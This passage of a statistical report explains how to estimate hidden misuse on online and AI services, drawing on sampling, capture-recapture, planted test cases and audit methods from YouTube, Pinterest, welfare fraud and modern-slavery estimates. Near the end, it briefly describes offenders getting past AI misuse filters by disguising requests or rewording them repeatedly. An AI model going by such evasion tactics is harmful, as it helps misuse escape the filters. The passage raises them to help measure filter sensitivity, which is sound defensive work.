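|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

YouTube multiplies each group's rate by its share of all views and adds the results to get the overall rate, which is 0.20% here. The standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points. If YouTube instead drew 4,000 views from the whole site without grouping them, the standard deviation would be 0.071 points, and it would need about 6,800 reviews to bring that down to 0.054. The gain is useful but modest, because the lowest-risk group is so large that it still takes half the reviews.

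Over a quarter, the daily samples add up to hundreds of thousands of views, and the margin of error shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points. Barnett mistakenly gives 0.01% as the rate in his conclusion, although his table lists a rate of 0.18% for early 2021.

On YouTube, too, a count and a sampled rate have moved in opposite directions. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* puts the violative view rate, the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, at 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.16% to 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, a fall of about three quarters. Over the same period, the number of individual videos that YouTube removed in a quarter rose from at most 8.3 million to almost 9.6 million. Anyone judging by removals alone would have thought the problem was growing.

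The sampled rate still depends on the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the rate in early 2025. The rate also leaves out spam and livestreams. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, its confidence interval doesn't account for the quality of reviewers' judgements. Barnett didn't assess that quality either.

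### Pinterest's daily estimate

Reviewing thousands of items a day is expensive if people do all of it. The image-sharing service Pinterest now has a language model do most of the labelling, in a system described by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Like Meta and YouTube, Pinterest estimates a share of views:

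prevalence = sum of (C × Y) ÷ sum of C

C is the number of views a post received that day, and Y is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Pinterest knows C for every post from its logs, but it can learn Y only by examining the post, so it draws a sample. Each post gets a weight:

weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, and ε is a small number that keeps posts with very low scores in the draw. The engineers choose the exponents ν and γ. If both are 0, every post has the same chance of selection. If ν is 1 and γ is 0, the chance is proportional to views, and if both are 1, it is proportional to views multiplied by risk score (ignoring ε). A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so new posts can enter the sample. The probability p that a single draw picks a given post is that post's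 weight divided by the sum of all weights.

A language model then labels each post in the sample. It receives the post's images and text, along with an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence. Pinterest tests the model against labels from its policy experts before using it, and people later recheck a random part of its daily output. On the experts' test sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy at Pinterest.

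Since the draw favours risky posts, the raw share of violations in the sample is far too high. The estimator corrects for this by dividing by the probability of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (C ÷ p)

Both sums run over the sampled posts only. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that selection is proportional to views multiplied by risk score, and that the sample has 200 posts. Of these, 100 have a score of 0.5, and 20 of them break the policy. The other 100 have a score of 0.01, and one of them does. C ÷ p is then proportional to 1 divided by the score, so each high-score post counts as 2 and each low-score post as 100:

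estimated prevalence = (20 × 2 + 1 × 100) ÷ (100 × 2 + 100 × 100) = 140 ÷ 10,200 = 1.4%

In the raw sample, 21 of 200 posts (10.5%) broke the policy. Reweighting corrects the distortion in that figure, but a single low-score post then accounts for 100 of the 140 estimated violations. If the sample had missed that post, the estimate would have been 0.4%.

The confidence interval reflects this. For each sampled post, Pinterest calculates r = (C × Y − estimated prevalence × C) ÷ p, which measures how far the post departs from the estimate. With m posts in the sample:

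margin of error = 1.96 × √(sum of r² ÷ (m × (m − 1))) ÷ average of (C ÷ p)

In the example, this gives 1.9 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. Two hundred posts are far too few. Pinterest typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, and at that volume it can detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in a policy's average rate from one week to the next. Sampling with the risk scores also put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts into the sample as sampling by views alone.

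Because the estimator divides by p, Pinterest can retrain its enforcement models without biasing the estimate, though a worse risk score widens the interval. The engineers check this by running the old and new scores side by side and confirming that the two estimates agree.

However, labelling errors can bias the result. Dobi and colleagues offer the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option for removing the expected false positives. They leave it out of the daily figure for simplicity and monitor the language model's error rates instead. As with a frozen filter, this is reasonable for following a trend as long as the error rates hold steady, but riskier for estimating the level of prevalence.

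Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of user reports that reviewers had confirmed. Dobi and colleagues don't say how weakly, but they give three reasons: users leave many harms unreported, some people look for the forbidden content and so won't report it, and rare categories produce too few reports to analyse. These reasons apply at least as strongly to AI services.

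### A sample of AI sessions

An AI service could use the same approach with sessions instead of views. Suppose it has 10 million sessions in a month and a classifier that scores each one for risk. Reviewers check a random 10,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring sessions and find 90 cases of misuse. They also check a random 10,000 of the remaining 9.9 million sessions and find none.

| | Sessions | Reviewed | Misuse found | Estimated misuse sessions | Plausible range |
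|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 900 | 720 to 1,080 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 90 | 900 | 700 to 4,000 |

The estimate is 900, but the second group may contain misuse that the sample of 10,000 sessions missed. If a share p of the group's sessions is misuse, the chance that 10,000 random ones contain no case is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 10,000, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In general, after n reviews without a single case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 of the group's 9.9 million sessions, more than three times the whole estimate.

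Sorting by score made the estimate only somewhat more precise. If the reviewers had drawn all 20,000 sessions from the whole service and found two cases, they would have estimated 1,000 misuse sessions, with a range of about 120 to 3,600. With sorting, the upper end is much the same, but the reviewers can be confident of at least 700 cases instead of 120.

The company could move some of its reviews to the larger group. With 2,000 reviews among the highest scores and 18,000 among the rest, the limit on the rest would fall to 1,650, but the margin on the 900 would grow from about 180 to about 410. To lower the limit to 300, reviewers would have to check 99,000 of the lower-scoring sessions without finding a case.

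A language model could label that many in a day, as Pinterest's does. But if it wrongly labelled one legitimate session in 10,000 as misuse, it would flag about ten of the 99,000, giving an estimate of about 1,000 misuse sessions even if there were none. Experts could recheck those ten but not the other 98,990, so the limit of 300 holds only if the model detects all the misuse in the sample. If it detects only half, the limit is 600.

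Anthropic and OpenAI publish totals of bans and child-safety reports, but these totals don't come from random samples. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania measures the prevalence of illness, not misuse.

A company would also have to choose whether to sample sessions or accounts. Sampling sessions works for misuse that a single session reveals. If users split a task across sessions, reviewers would do better to sample accounts and read everything each account did, though they would still miss tasks split across several accounts. A sample small enough to review would probably miss extremely rare misuse. If one session in the 10 million concerned a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of including it.

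### Random audits of public payments

For the same reason, governments use random samples to estimate fraud. The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited some randomly chosen tax returns, because audits of suspicious returns can't show how much tax everyone else fails to pay.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses random samples to estimate fraud in welfare benefits and state pensions. For the year to March 2026, a specialist team reviewed 13,043 randomly chosen claims, about 0.05% of the claims in payment for the benefits it examined. Reviewers compare the records in the department's systems, usually interview the claimant by phone, and ask for evidence. The department's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) warns against comparing the results directly with figures on investigations or convictions. The sample covers both detected and undetected fraud, whereas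 investigators see only cases that have been identified and selected.

According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid 3.2% of its spending that year, or £9.9 billion. It attributes 2.2% to fraud, 0.6% to claimants' honest mistakes and 0.4% to officials' mistakes.

Estimates from samples of a few thousand have wide margins of error. The team reviewed 3,998 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and found overpayments in 21% of them. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on this share is about 1.3 percentage points. The share of Universal Credit spending that was overpaid fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year, a difference of hundreds of millions of pounds, but the department couldn't rule out chance. AI misuse is probably much rarer than benefit overpayment, so a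 company would need far larger samples to detect a change of the same relative size.

The split between fraud and error depends on rules for judging intent. The department counts an overpayment as fraud if it has evidence of fraudulent intent or merely suspects it, and calls the result "not a measure of proven fraud". If a claimant stops cooperating with the review and the claim ends, the team assumes fraud. The team looks again at cases with missing evidence after four months. Until recently, it couldn't remove the assumed fraud for people who had gone back onto Universal Credit, because the department restored their payments without further checks. Once the department began checking them, the fraud estimate for the previous year fell by £130 million.

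Such a rule can greatly change an estimate, as it does for overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The headline figure was £660 million. It excludes another £1,030 million that went to people whose condition had improved but whom the department couldn't reasonably expect to know they should report it. Including that money would make the estimate from the same sample about two and a half times as high.

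Even experts who accept the sample can disagree about how to categorize the cases in it. The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, objects in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that the department blames some claimants for not declaring income from other benefits when its own records already show that income. These cases came to £62 million. The office also reports that the year's samples covered benefits making up 91% of spending. For the rest, the department uses rates from earlier years or from similar benefits.

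In the United States, reviewers examine a sample of payments made by Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs the programme, estimates that 6.55% of payments in traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, were improper, down from 7.66% the year before. The fact sheet gives no margins of error. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress, puts improper payments across all of Medicare, including private plans and drug coverage, at $56.7 billion.

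An improper payment doesn't meet the programme's requirements. It may be too high or too low, or have too little paperwork for a reviewer to decide. Across the agency's programmes, most improper payments lacked adequate paperwork. In Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, missing or incomplete documents accounted for 77% of the improper total. Some improper payments cost the government nothing extra. In the programme that subsidises private insurance, about 43% of the improper total went to the right person in the right amount, but officials hadn't followed the required procedure.

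So the Medicare rate can be much higher than the rate of fraud. It can also leave out some fraud, because a doctor who bills for treatment that never happened and forges complete records may pass the review. Similarly, a reviewer at an AI company may find a security specialist's terse request suspicious and accept an attacker's detailed cover story.

### When reviewers can't tell

Reviewers of AI sessions usually have only the text, whereas a benefits reviewer can phone the claimant and ask for bank statements. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random sessions and judge 5 to be misuse, 9,900 to be legitimate and 95 to be unclear. Prevalence in the sample is between 0.05% and 1%, a twentyfold range. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because the share of unclear sessions would stay about the same.

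Publishing both ends of the range would be more honest than forcing every session into one category. The company could also contact the users behind unclear sessions, as the benefits department does. But people who had misused the service would have good reason to lie or not answer, and a business doing confidential work might too. If the company counted silence as misuse, it would be making the same assumption as the department with less justification.

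Privacy also limits the sample, because a company can't draw sessions from customers whose contracts forbid it to read their traffic. If 20% of sessions are off limits, and prevalence is 0.01% in the readable part but 0.1% in the rest, the overall rate is 0.028%, almost three times the estimate from the sample. A language model could label the sessions so that people have less to read, though they would still need to read some to check the model.

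A study of police records shows how much such checks can matter. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) estimated how often the police deal with vulnerable people. They had a small language model read 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force and look for signs that someone involved was mentally ill, misused drugs, depended on alcohol or was homeless. The model labelled every passage five times for each sign. The researchers then reviewed 250 passages themselves and used the errors they found to correct the estimates.

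| Sign of vulnerability | Logs with any evidence, according to the model | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model overstated all four, homelessness more than threefold. It tended to treat anyone away from home as homeless, including people staying in a hotel or hospital. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes like this. The researchers had to use a small one because the data couldn't leave a secure computer.

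The model was much better at recognising when a passage contained no evidence. Relins and Birks checked 171 such labels for homelessness and agreed with all of them. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of those labels could still be wrong. The interval in the table doesn't reflect this uncertainty because they calculated it by resampling the passages they had reviewed, and resampling 171 correct labels never produces an error. An undetected error rate of 1.8% among these labels would matter even for something found in 3% of logs. If misuse occurs in 0.01% of AI sessions, a check like this would provide almost no information about how much of it the model overlooks.

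Control-room staff had also flagged some logs for mental ill health, drugs or alcohol, but these flags would have been a poor substitute for reading the text. The model found strong evidence of mental ill health in 220 logs without a flag, and no evidence in 121 of the 358 logs that had one. Some flags may have reflected information from other police systems, but police partners also told the researchers that busy staff don't apply flags consistently.

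### When the labels drift

People's judgements can also change over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the increases largely to better training and new working methods for the reviewers who label the samples. The next quarter, the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in the estimate for violent content on Facebook to improved training in labelling.

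If the training made reviewers more accurate, the new figures are closer to the truth and the old ones were too low. The trend is still misleading, because people may have seen no more nudity than before. Drift can matter more than sample size. Dobi and colleagues found that for many of Pinterest's policies, day-to-day swings came less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in the topics people posted about, neither of which can be reduced by labelling more posts.

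A company can measure drift in labelling by having its newly trained reviewers relabel part of an old sample. If they find 0.09% where earlier reviewers found 0.06%, the difference comes from the labelling, since the posts are the same. Pinterest sometimes relabels earlier samples for this reason when a policy changes.

Meta's latest figures would benefit from such a check. In March 2026, the company announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next enforcement report, estimated nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that found violations its older systems had missed, which is plausible. But if the labelling method changed between the two estimates, some of the fall could come from the new labels. Relabelling the late-2025 sample with the new tools would show how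 much of the fall they explain.

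## Estimating the number of undetected cases

Random samples are of little help in measuring misuse that occurs once in 10 million sessions, and they can't reveal misuse that reviewers don't recognise. Other methods estimate the number of undetected cases from the known cases and how people found them.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later making a second catch. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, gives the example of two catches of 100 fish each. If 20 fish in the second catch are marked, that catch contained a fifth of the marked fish. It presumably also contained a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

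The same reasoning works for lists of accounts. Suppose an AI company's filter leads to 600 accounts engaged in misuse, fraud reports from banks lead to 200, and 40 accounts are on both lists. The banks found 40 of the filter's 600, or 6.7%. If they also found 6.7% of all the accounts engaged in misuse, then:

total = accounts on list 1 × accounts on list 2 ÷ accounts on both = 600 × 200 ÷ 40 = 3,000

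The two sources together found 760 different accounts out of an estimated total of 3,000, which leaves about 2,240 undetected. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is about 2,200 to 3,700. The estimate is much less precise when misuse is rarer. With lists of 60 and 20 accounts and four in common, the estimated total is 300, but one more match would lower it to 240 and one fewer would raise it to 400. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025) also warn in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation* that such estimates can be substantially biased when the samples or the population are small.

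The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an account's chance of being on the other. In each row below, the true number of accounts is 3,000, and the two lists contain 600 and 200 accounts.

| How the lists are related | Accounts on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 40 | 3,000 |
| The company passes its list to the banks, which check those accounts first | 120 | 1,000 |
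| The company bans accounts before they can defraud a bank's customers | 10 | 12,000 |
| Careless users are easier for both sources to find | 91 | About 1,300 |

In the last row, neither source influences the other. The filter finds 50% of the 1,000 careless users and 5% of the 2,000 careful ones, while the banks find 18% and 1%. The overlap is therefore almost entirely careless users, and the formula treats the careful users as if they were as easy to find as the careless ones. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) proves that with two lists, this kind of difference between people can only lower the estimate in large populations. In one of the paper's examples, the two lists together contain 20% of all cases, and the formula gives only five ninths of the true total.

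The estimate leaves out people whom neither source could ever find. If another 5,000 people misuse open models on their own computers and never come to a bank's attention, the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 3,000.

### Victims of modern slavery in the UK

The best-known use of this method on a hidden crime is Silverman's estimate of how many people in the UK were potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. Silverman was then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The National Crime Agency had identified 2,744 potential victims from five lists, which came from the police (including the agency's own cases), local authorities, non-governmental organisations, government bodies and the general public. Only 221 of these people appeared on more than one list.

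Applying the two-list formula to different pairs of these lists gives wildly different totals:

| Pair of lists | Cases on each | Cases on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police and charities | 1,169 and 567 | 68 | 9,747 |
| Police and government bodies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,647 |
| Charities and government bodies | 567 and 807 | 25 | 18,303 |
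| Police and general public | 1,169 and 336 | 11 | 35,708 |

Silverman suggests reasons for the dependence. Local authorities refer victims to charities and the police, which increases the overlap. But some charities are reluctant to share information with the government, and tips from the public often lack the detail needed to match them with other records, and both of these reduce the overlap.

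With more than two lists, a statistician can estimate some of these links instead of assuming that there are none. This extension is called multiple systems estimation. Five lists have 31 possible combinations, such as "police only" or "police and charities", and Silverman fitted a model to the number of people in each:

log(expected number) = μ + one term for each list + one term for each linked pair

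For people on no list, every term except μ drops out, so their expected number is e^μ. The estimate of μ was 9.056, which gives about 8,569 people. Adding the 2,744 known cases gives a total of 11,313, with a 95% interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The government rounded this interval to 10,000 to 13,000.

The other terms describe the lists and the links between them. The police term was −2.149, so the model predicts e^(9.056 − 2.149), or about 1,000 people, on the police list alone. The actual number was 995. The term for the link between local authorities and charities multiplies the expected overlap by 4.6. Silverman added such links one at a time, as long as each clearly improved the fit, and included six of the ten possible pairs.

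### The dispute over the estimate

*Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented the estimate to a wider audience. *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) later concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose.

One objection from Whitehead and colleagues is that Silverman used the same data to choose the links and to calculate the margin of error, without accounting for the chance of choosing the wrong links. They simulated 10,000 datasets from a model with 8,432 undetected victims and applied the published procedure to each. Its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time, and its average estimate was 12,193. When they kept all ten links for the real data, the estimated total hardly changed, but the interval widened to 6,155–20,761.

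Their other objection, which is harder to address, is that the model has no terms for links among three lists at once, such as a link between the police and charities that is stronger for cases the local authority knows about. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because the data include only people who appear on at least one list. Whitehead and colleagues tried another standard way of choosing terms, which kept two of the three-way links, and got a total of 5,552 with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. This does not overlap with the original model's interval. With every two-way and three-way link included, the interval ran from 2,751, meaning almost no undetected victims, to 64,373.

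*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), the defenders thought the simulation should have left out the four links that Silverman's model omits, and that the critics' argument would disqualify statistical modelling in general. The critics answered that a method has to work whatever the truth is, and that a link can exist even if the data are too sparse to confirm it. They accepted that a newer technique, which repeats the choice of links on resampled data, was promising. It gives an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 for the same victims, but doesn't deal with three-way links.

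*Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) also found unstable estimates. Silverman's preferred approach gave 11,000 to 14,000 victims, but an established alternative gave a median of 23,000 because some models that fit the data reasonably well produce much higher estimates. These high estimates disappeared when Silverman left out tips from the public.

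Binette and Steorts tested such methods on totals they already knew. For example, 94 people were on the local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on at least one other list. The researchers hid the other 54 and tried to estimate the total of 94 from how the lists overlapped for the remaining 40. Across ten such tests, four methods gave estimates that were typically 16% to 41% too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true total in 60% to 90% of cases. Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but the tests included only people whom someone had already identified. Victims whom nobody finds may differ from them in ways that make the estimates less accurate.

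The critics have the better argument about precision, because a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000 depends on an assumption that nobody can check. Still, the authorities very likely didn't know of most victims, since victims have many reasons to stay hidden. The critics suggest following the number of known victims over time, but like any enforcement count, that number can rise even when the number of actual victims doesn't. The number of potential victims referred to the UK's official support system rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024. *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (Silverman, 2020) attributes the increase in the years after the Modern Slavery Act of 2015 mostly to greater awareness, more reporting and better recording.

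Silverman also wrote there that repeating the 2013 exercise would probably not give a meaningful comparison, partly because the new law had changed how victims come to light. The Office for National Statistics' *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) similarly found no suitable method for counting victims accurately. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) calls it premature to give up on multiple systems estimation and recommends a new estimate every three years. Researchers at the Rights Lab in Nottingham, the institute with which Silverman published the 2019 analysis, wrote the report. They also note that the Home Office now merges several referrals of the same person into one record, which erases the overlap that the method needs.

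### Lists of accounts engaged in AI misuse

An AI company could easily erase the overlap from its records in the same way. If its filter gets an account banned and a victim complains about that account a week later, staff may close the complaint without recording it as a second discovery. To measure the overlap, the company would have to log every source that finds an account and whether that source had received a tip from another.

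If the lists come from two AI companies, someone banned by one may move to the other, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Accounts belonging to the same person are also hard to match across companies. If investigators recognise only 20 of the 40 matches in the first example, the estimate doubles to 6,000.

Legitimate accounts listed by mistake also distort the estimate. Suppose half the accounts on each list are legitimate, and none of these appears on both. The correct lists would have 300 and 100 accounts, with the same 40 in common, and the estimate would be 750 instead of 3,000. Raw flags are therefore useless for this estimate, and even lists of reviewed cases have to be very accurate. *The impact of linkage errors and erroneous captures* (Gerritse, Bakker and van der Heijden, 2017) analyses both kinds of error for official registers.

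No company or researcher appears to have published an estimate of total AI misuse using capture-recapture, planted cases or a detection model. The closest applications concern other online services. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) estimates how many commercial accounts attackers had taken over at a provider where specialists could not review every suspicious account. It uses the benchmark multiplier, a method related to capture-recapture, which divides the number of break-ins that specialists had confirmed by the share of all break-ins that this number represents. That share is estimated from a random sample of accounts. If specialists had confirmed 600 break-ins and the sample suggested that these were a fifth of the total, the estimate would be 3,000.

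For Snapchat, Pihur (2022), in *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, uses repeated reports from a single source. Each offender has some number of targets, and each target reports the offender with the same probability. If that probability is 20%, an offender with one target has an 80% chance of never being reported, while one with ten targets has only an 11% chance. The number of offenders reported once, twice, three times and so on therefore contains information about how many have no reports:

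all offenders = reported offenders ÷ (1 − share never reported)

To estimate that share, Pihur has to assume that the number of targets per offender follows a power law, in which most offenders have very few targets and a handful have a great many. In simulations that followed the same assumptions, the estimates were close to the true values when the reporting probability was well above 1%, but erratic when it was 1%. Pihur, who works for Snapchat's owner, published no totals for the real service.

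An AI company could count flags per account instead of reports. But if it bans people after their first or second flag, it loses the repeat flags that the statistical model relies on. Users who plan to stay hidden may also trigger far fewer flags per misuse than others do.

### Planted cases

A company can avoid much of the trouble with dependent lists by creating one of the lists itself. Auditors mix fake invoices with real ones to see whether anyone pays them, and airports send staff through security with hidden weapons. Planted cases serve the same purpose as the marked fish, since the company knows exactly how many there are. If a filter catches 180 of 200 planted sessions, its sensitivity is about 90%, and the company can estimate the total number of real cases by dividing its confirmed cases by 0.9.

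This approach is especially useful for very rare misuse, because a company can measure how well its filter catches requests for biological weapons even if no user has ever made such a request. Suppose reviewers confirm no real case in a year. If the filter catches 90% of such requests, the chance that it missed two separate attempts is only 1%, so there was probably at most one. If it catches 30%, the chance that it missed eight is still 6%. Finding no cases is therefore much better evidence that misuse is rare when the filter is good. These figures assume that the attempts are unrelated, but one skilled person could get all eight through with the same trick.

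AI companies already run their filters on prepared examples, usually outside the live service. Planting the examples in live traffic would also test what happens after a filter flags a case, including whether a busy reviewer recognises it. The reviewers can't be told which sessions are tests, and the testers need accounts with a plausible age, payment method and history. The company also has to remove the planted cases from its published totals.

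The harder problem is whether the testers behave like real offenders. Suppose there are only two kinds of misuse:

| Kind of request | Sensitivity | Share of planted cases | Share of real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Disguised as ordinary work | 40% | 20% | 70% |

The test gives an overall sensitivity of 86%, but the filter catches only 57% of real misuse. With 900 confirmed cases, the company would estimate a total of 1,042 when the true total is 1,568. It can correct this by sorting the confirmed cases by kind and dividing each count by the filter's sensitivity to that kind. About 461 would be openly harmful and 439 disguised, and 461 ÷ 0.98 + 439 ÷ 0.40 gives the correct total. This works only if the testers have thought of every kind of disguise that offenders use. A company that takes its planted cases from misuse it has already caught will probably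 overestimate its filter's sensitivity, and the filter may have been trained on those same cases. Expert testers can underestimate the sensitivity if they are much more skilled than the typical offender.

Real offenders also learn from each refusal. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being caught, somebody who rewords a request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one version through. A test that sends each request once would still show a 90% detection rate. To imitate such a person, testers need a goal, access to the filter's responses and several weeks. The company should record whether they reach the goal as well as how many requests the filter blocks. The result applies only to the methods known at the time, so the company would have to repeat the test regularly.

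### Differences between inspectors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to apply a multiplier of 3.28 to some of the unreported income its examiners found, because a study had estimated that they missed $2.28 for every dollar they detected. A single multiplier treats all examiners as equally good. In the late 1980s, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection controlled estimation, which uses audit results to jointly estimate tax evasion and how well examiners detect it. The IRS used this method in its estimates of unpaid tax for years between 2001 and 2016.

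In its simplest form, the model has two unknowns:

share of returns with detected evasion = share with evasion × examiner's detection rate

Suppose three examiners are each randomly assigned 1,000 tax returns and find evasion in 120, 90 and 60 of them. Random assignment makes the three groups of taxpayers alike, apart from chance, so the differences must come mainly from the examiners. The second examiner is three quarters as good at detecting evasion as the first, and the third is half as good. If one examiner finds more evasion among shop owners than among employees, and evasion is equally easy to detect in both groups, then shop owners evade more.

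These comparisons show which examiners are better than others, but not how much evasion the best one misses. All three examiners would report the same results whether the first catches everything and 12% of taxpayers evade, or the first catches half and 24% evade. Estimating the true rate therefore requires a further assumption. One is that the best examiners miss nothing. Another is a mathematical formula for how evasion depends on things like income and tax rates, and how detection depends on the examiner. The data may then fit one level of evasion better than another, but a different formula could favour a different level. Evasion that every examiner misses doesn't appear in the data, just as people on no list don't appear in capture-recapture data.

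An AI company could assign sessions to its reviewers at random and compare how much misuse each one reports. But a reviewer who reports twice as much as a colleague may be more perceptive or just more suspicious. The simple model depends on the assumption that nobody reports misuse that didn't happen, which is a poor assumption when almost all sessions are legitimate.

Having two reviewers check the same sessions helps to estimate how many cases go undetected, provided that a third person with more information checks every case either of them reports. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 real cases, the other finds 40, and 30 of those cases are the same. Capture-recapture then estimates a total of 80, ten more than the reviewers found between them. The true number is probably higher, because well-disguised cases are hard for both reviewers to spot.

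Changing the threshold can also provide the variation, with fewer assumptions. A company could lower the threshold for review on a randomly chosen tenth of its sessions, without blocking anything extra, so that users have nothing new to react to. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 cases above the usual threshold in that tenth, and 24 between the two thresholds. The whole service then had about 1,140 cases above the lower threshold, and the usual one misses at least a fifth of all misuse. Reviewers would have to read many more legitimate sessions to find the extra 24, and they still wouldn't see misuse that the classifier scores as completely harmless.
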